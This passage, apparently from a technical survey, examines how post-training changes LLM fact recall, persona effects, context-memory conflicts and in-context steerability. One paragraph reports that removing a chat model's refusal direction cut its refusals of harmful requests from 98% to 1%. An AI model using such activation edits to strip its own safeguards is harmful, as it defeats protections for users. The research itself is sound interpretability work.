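In every model, patching had the largest effect at the subject, the object and the last token. For Llama, the correlation between the base and chat maps was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. One of these datasets used facts from the fine-tuning data, so the agreement wasn't limited to facts absent from that data. The researchers simplified the maps by setting the lower half of the range to zero and rounding the rest, which hides small differences. Even so, individual positions differed by as much as 0.5 on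 a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then patched activations between the base and chat models. The base model's activations almost always worked in the chat model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones that don't work in the base model.

To study truthfulness, Du and colleagues averaged a model's activations over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones. The resulting direction was very similar in base and chat models. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the chat model's activations into true and false about as accurately as one built from the chat model's own direction, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on all six test datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the chat model's activations, or subtracting it, also changed its verdicts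 about as effectively as using its own direction.

The base model's refusal direction transferred much less well. Removing the Llama chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Adding the base model's direction to the version with supervised fine-tuning alone made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests. This suggests that refusal changed in stages, and that Du and colleagues' conclusion of limited transfer fits the final chat model better than the intermediate one.

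Post-training also changes how confident models are, and Du and colleagues tested whether *entropy neurons* cause this change. These neurons spread out or concentrate a model's probabilities while hardly affecting which token ranks highest. The researchers selected ten in the last layer of each model and found largely the same ones in base and chat models, with similar properties. Entropy neurons therefore don't explain the change in confidence, and its cause remains unknown.

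These results fit the idea that post-training mostly changes when and how a model uses its knowledge. They come from short, unambiguous statements and small models, so they don't show that post-training leaves more complex knowledge unchanged. Du and colleagues also didn't test instruction following, which they left for later because they found it hard to define.

### Expert roles and factual accuracy

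If a role changes only the mode, telling a model that it is a lawyer shouldn't give it any legal knowledge, but it could help the model use knowledge that it has and doesn't use by default. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested this with 162 roles, including occupations, family members and kinds of AI, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Using chat models from four families, they compared prompts such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer" with the question alone.

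None of the 162 roles improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over the question alone. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy. The two Qwen2.5 models in the main comparison, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to all the roles, whereas more roles lowered accuracy for Llama 3 70B than for its smaller version. Roles that matched the subject of the question led to slightly higher accuracy than other roles.

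Choosing the best role separately for each question raised accuracy considerably. But a question counts as correct under this method if any of 162 attempts succeeds, so, as with pass@20, chance variation in the answers raises the score. The gain therefore may not mean that the right expert role helps the model find the right answer. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

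An expert role might help a base model more than an instruction-tuned one, because a base model has no default persona and its training text includes answers by people who are guessing. Zheng and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't confirm this.

Later studies agree that expert roles do not reliably improve recall, but they differ on how often the roles lower performance. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm. Irrelevant details in a role, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that all its expert prompts lowered accuracy on MMLU, and that the shortest lowered it least. On MT-Bench, long expert prompts improved scores in five of eight categories,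 including writing and role-play. A "Safety Monitor" role also made a model refuse more attacks.

The 2026 paper suggests that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of factual recall. This would fit the pattern, but a lower score could also come from a longer prompt or a change in how the model presents its answer. To separate such causes, researchers need a comparison prompt that changes the wording but not the role. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as this comparison. Answers varied more across personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. So personas affect answers beyond the effect of rewording, though they don't reliably make them more accurate.

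### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt can also contradict what a model has memorized. For example, a company's assistant may have to answer from a new price list although its weights contain the old prices. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets and repeatedly tested during training whether the models answered from the prompt or from memory.

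One test used biographies of 500 real people with some of the facts replaced. Another had 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. In a third, the prompt was a familiar saying with an instruction to end it with the wrong word, as in "Write a phrase that ends in heavy. Absence makes the heart grow". A model that recalls the saying instead of following the instruction would answer "fonder".

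The models' reliance on the prompt rose early in training and then fell, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. When Llama 2 was trained on the TULU dataset, its accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Averaged over the tests, its reliance on the prompt went from about 30% to 60% and then back to around 35%. Goyal and colleagues call this rise and fall *context-parametric inversion*. Telling the models to prefer the prompt didn't prevent it.

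These averages don't show that a chat model relies on the prompt less than its base version, since 35% is still above 30%. The size and even the direction of the difference depend on when training stops. The base model's starting score is also hard to interpret because it hadn't yet learned the fine-tuning template used for the questions, so it may have failed some for reasons unrelated to memory.

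The researchers tested several explanations for the decline. About 5% of the examples in the Alpaca dataset mention countries or capitals, but removing them didn't stop the decline on a test with false capitals, so the model wasn't just memorising those facts. Keeping only the examples that came with a text to work from didn't help either. The decline nearly stopped when the researchers removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the text. If a training example supplies an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asks which country he plays for, the model can answer correctly without using the overview.

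A simplified model shows how such examples could cause the decline. Suppose the input has a context c ("Bangkok"), a subject s ("Thailand") and a relation r ("capital"). A one-layer network with a single attention head gives each possible answer v a score:

score(v) = a_c × C(v) + a_s × S(v) + a_r × R(v)

C(v), S(v) and R(v) are how strongly each part of the input favours v, and the a terms are how much attention each part receives. Early in training, the largest errors come from examples whose answers appear only in the context, so training raises a_c, the attention on the context. Once the model answers these well, more of the remaining error comes from examples whose answers it has already stored, so training shifts attention back to the subject. If a later prompt gives "Chiang Mai" as the capital of Thailand, the extra attention on "Thailand" makes the model more likely to answer "Bangkok".

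Goyal and colleagues proved this result only under simplifying assumptions. In a real model, attention to the context also rose and fell, but they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers. The filtering experiment is the stronger evidence because changing the training data nearly removed the effect.

Adding training examples with deliberately false facts helped only on tests similar to those examples. When the added data equaled 10% of Alpaca in size, models followed the altered biographies more often but got no better at writing sayings with the wrong ending. Accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading-comprehension test, fell from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless uses false-fact examples to make a model rely more on retrieved documents, a task closer to what such examples train.

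Other work supports the idea that the mix of training data matters more than instruction tuning itself. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets required the model to use earlier text. Marking those examples during training improved performance on tasks that depend on context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained with supplied texts relied more on the prompt and less on stored knowledge. But in *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training a chat model to stay faithful to supplied texts lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

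Relying on the prompt isn't always right. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) examines cases where a retrieved document determines the answer even though it contradicts what the model has stored. Following the document is right if it is an updated price list but wrong if it is a hoax. A score for following the context therefore measures which source determined the answer, not whether that source was correct.

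### Bringing out a skill or adapting to new information

In the Spectrum Tuning study, Sorensen and colleagues separate two uses of a prompt that are usually both called "in-context learning." In *elicitation*, the prompt brings out knowledge or a skill the model already has. *In-context steerability* is the model's ability to use new information in the prompt to override a prior and match a new pattern.

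A chemistry question usually has one correct answer, so examples can only help the model find or present it. But when the model predicts a stranger's answer to a survey question, several answers are plausible at first, and it has to use the person's earlier answers to work out which is most likely. General knowledge helps, but no fact stored in the weights determines the answer.

Sorensen and colleagues compiled Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources. Many involve predicting one person's opinions, ratings or preferences. Others involve generating more items from a varied set, such as poems in a particular form, or the next draw from a random process, such as a biased coin. A prompt gives a series of examples from the same person or process, sometimes after a description of the task.

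They tested the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each output yₖ, they measured the loss

loss = − log p(yₖ | z, y₀, …, yₖ₋₁)

where z is the description and the earlier y's are the outputs already shown. (Some tasks also have inputs, which the formula omits.) For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they also checked whether the model's most probable answer was correct. They averaged both measures over every number of examples, from one up to as many as fitted in 1,024 tokens.

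The choice of format favoured the chat models. The researchers tested base models only with a plain layout labelled "Description", "Input" and "Output". They tested chat models with this layout and two chat-style versions, and reported the best result. An unfamiliar layout is therefore unlikely to explain a poor result for the chat models, although it is possible that none of the three was ideal.

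The chat version's accuracy was significantly worse in 35 comparisons, about the same in 33 and better in 7. These counts add up to 75, as do the corresponding counts for loss, so the paper's stated total of 76 is probably a mistake. Two of the seven improvements were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference optimisation trains models to do.

The same experiment gave the opposite result on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU and DROP. Of 24 comparisons, the chat version did better in 8, about the same in 13 and worse in 2, with one unaccounted for. So post-training didn't make the models worse at everything when the prompt contained examples. But the chat models might have done as well without the examples, so these scores don't show that the examples helped.

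The differences in loss were much larger. The chat versions of Gemma and Qwen did worse in all 50 of their comparisons, while Llama's did worse in 11, the same in 11 and better in 3. On tasks with free-text answers, the chat versions had higher losses in 117 of 144 comparisons and lower losses in 2. The table shows four of the tasks, with the base model's result followed by the chat model's. Higher accuracy and lower loss are better.

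| Predicting one person's … | Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers in a survey of values | Accuracy | 42.1 → 40.4 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 41.6 → 39.4 |
| | Loss | 1.50 → 4.10 | 1.74 → 4.35 | 1.57 → 1.76 |
| choices of flights (synthetic data) | Accuracy | 41.2 → 40.6 | 43.7 → 40.8 | 42.0 → 40.2 |
| | Loss | 1.32 → 4.06 | 1.29 → 2.92 | 1.45 → 1.41 |
| preferred chatbot replies | Accuracy | 38.0 → 44.6 | 52.0 → 46.3 | 36.0 → 39.5 |
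| | Loss | 1.62 → 4.94 | 1.47 → 4.39 | 1.76 → 1.77 |
| guesses in a number game | Accuracy | 64.3 → 65.6 | 69.8 → 71.0 | 62.5 → 67.5 |
| | Loss | 0.705 → 1.80 | 0.697 → 1.28 | 0.864 → 0.770 |

On the survey, accuracy fell by less than 2 points from Gemma's base model to its chat model, but loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical probability given to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to less than 2%. The chat model was far too confident when it was wrong. Part of the decline therefore comes from overconfidence, and rescaling the chat model's probabilities might reduce the loss without making it any better at using the examples.

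A low score for "in-context steerability" can have several causes. The model may ignore the examples, start with a stronger prior, or follow the examples but give too little probability to other answers. Averaging over different numbers of examples also hides how quickly each model improves. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples would help distinguish a strong prior from slow learning.

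### Why post-training might reduce steerability

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three explanations for their main result and leave testing them to future work. Instruction tuning may create priors so strong that examples can't easily override them. It may train models too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer. Or developers may have overfitted their models to particular benchmarks. This last explanation would account for the good results on standard tests better than it would account for the poor results elsewhere.

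Some evidence comes from Spectrum Tuning, a method that trains a base model on many Spectrum Suite tasks, with the examples in random order. Only the outputs count towards the loss, and a fifth of the prompts omit the task description. To predict the first output well, the model has to spread its probability over all plausible answers. For later outputs, it has to use the examples it has already seen.

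On tasks from sources left out of training, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Accuracy improved in only 3, stayed about the same in 10 and fell in 2. So the method improved the probabilities the models assigned more than the answers they chose.

The researchers also applied Spectrum Tuning to the chat models. Before this, the chat models' loss on the held-out multiple-choice tasks averaged 2.62 times that of the Spectrum-tuned base models. Afterward, the ratio was 1.08, and the chat models were slightly more accurate than the tuned base models. This suggests that ordinary post-training hadn't destroyed the ability to adapt to new information, although the extra training could instead have retaught it.

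Another comparison suggests that training on single-answer tasks is not harmful in itself. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on either about 3,900 sequences from standard capability tasks or the same number from Spectrum Suite. Both sets of trained models had a multiple-choice loss of 1.03 on the same relative scale, compared with 1.19 for untuned base models, and their accuracy was almost identical. The models trained on capability data did worse on measures of diversity and of matching the spread of human opinions. However, the capability examples used the same multi-example format as Spectrum Suite, and the training included neither preference optimisation nor reinforcement learning, so ordinary post-training on such tasks could still reduce steerability.

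Spectrum tuning doesn't replace ordinary post-training. On a test of precise instruction following, Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 40.7%, about the same as the base model's 43.6% and far below the chat model's 80.6%. All the models in the study had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether the results apply to frontier models.

Tasks that call for many different answers show why base models need elicitation. On 22 tasks where a program could check each answer, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid when the prompt contained only a description. Chat models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time but repeated themselves, and Gemma's chat version gave only about six different valid answers in 100 attempts. Adding three examples to the prompt made the base models' outputs valid much more often, and the base models then produced more different valid answers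 than the chat models did. The examples only needed to show the base models what kind of text to write, not teach them the answers.

### Tests that separate recall from a change of mode

A developer can't tell from a single correct answer what role the prompt played. Changing one part of the prompt at a time gives better evidence. The table lists four such tests.

| Change to the prompt | Sign of recall or existing knowledge | Sign that the prompt supplied the answer or rule |
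|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | The same fact, perhaps phrased differently | The answer changes with the cues in the wording |
| Swap the labels in the examples | The usual labels | The swapped labels |
| Ask about an invented person or place | No reliable answer unless the prompt gives one | The answer given in the prompt |
| Put a false statement in the prompt | The true answer | The false answer |

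Fierro and colleagues measured how often LLaMA 7B and ten instruction-tuned versions of it kept the same top answer when a question was reworded, for example from "was born in" to "is originally from". The base model did so 81.9% of the time and the tuned models between 80.5% and 84.8%. Six of the ten tuned models improved by more than 1.4 points, the smallest difference the researchers considered meaningful.

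They also looked for the cause inside the models. After tuning, the activations at the subject pointed to more of the subject's known attributes, but representations of the relation did not improve. Some tuned models were no more consistent than the base model despite the extra attributes, and they tended to be worse at extracting the right one. Instruction tuning can therefore change how reliably a model retrieves a fact even if the fact is still stored in much the same place.

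Swapped labels are a better test than random ones, which a model can ignore once it has recognised the task. Invented facts rule out recall more completely, since the weights can't contain the capital of a country that a researcher made up. The invented name should still be unlike any real one, or the model may guess from the resemblance.

Responses to false statements are the hardest to interpret. If a passage states that Lyon is the capital of France and the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital, it may have failed to use the passage, or it may have treated the statement as a mistake. Asking "What does the passage give as the capital?" removes this ambiguity. A model that answers "Lyon" to that question and "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" can use both the passage and its stored knowledge, and can distinguish between them.

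### Working through the answer "Lima"

Suppose a chat model receives three questions about the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya, each with a one-word answer, and then "What is the capital of Peru?". It answers "Lima", whereas without the examples it answers "The capital of Peru is Lima." The fact is the same, and the question already makes the task clear, so the examples have changed only the format.

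The examples do more when the last input is just the word "Peru". Without them, the model might describe the country, translate its name or ask what the user wants to know. As in the Bayesian account of examples, the probability of "Lima" is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each one is. In a hypothetical case, the examples raise the probability that the task is to name a capital from 20% to 98%. If the model gives "Lima" a probability of 95% when naming the capital and almost none otherwise, the overall probability of "Lima" rises from 19% to 93%. The examples make the model more accurate without teaching it anything about Peru.

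Replacing the capitals in the examples with currencies (euro, yen and shilling) tests this explanation. If the model then answers "sol" for Peru, the examples determined which stored fact it retrieved. The function vectors that make a model name a country's capital are consistent with this explanation, because they specify only the task, and the rest of the network must still supply the city.

To test whether the model can use a new fact, a developer could write a prompt that describes an invented country, Veldora, whose capital is Osk. The model could correctly name Veldora's capital only by using the prompt. The developer could then add a story in which Peru has moved its capital to Cusco. Answering "Cusco" to a question about the story would show that the model can set aside a stored fact when the task calls for it. Answering "Lima" would suggest that the model had recalled the stored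 fact instead, provided the question was clearly about the story.

### When a persona withholds a fact

Recall is harder to distinguish from a change of mode when a role implies not knowing something. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to play a sixteenth-century physician, and a user asks what causes plague. A faithful answer might blame bad air. The model's weights still contain the fact that a bacterium causes plague, but the model omits it to stay in character, so it would be a mistake to score the answer as a failure of recall.

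A lower score can even mean that a role prompt worked. *Principled Personas* includes fidelity to a persona's relevant attributes among the goals of a good role prompt. A model that plays a beginner convincingly should make a beginner's mistakes, so its accuracy reflects both how well it plays the role and what it knows.

Asking the same question without the role, or after telling the model to drop it, can show that the model still recalls the fact. A classifier based on the truthfulness direction might detect this while the model is playing the role. But Du and colleagues tested that direction on plain requests to label statements true or false, with no persona. During role-play, the activations could represent what is true in the physician's world rather than in ours.

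An explicit ban on stored knowledge causes the same problem in tests of retrieved documents. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested questions about entities from Wikidata, a public database that the models had almost certainly seen in pretraining. An earlier clinical study had found that supplied facts helped only when the model hadn't already learned them in training, so they would be expected to help little here. The 2026 paper found a large benefit, and attributes the difference partly to its own comparison prompt, which forbade the model to use what it already knew. Allowing stored knowledge in the comparison would measure how much the documents add when the model can also use its memory.
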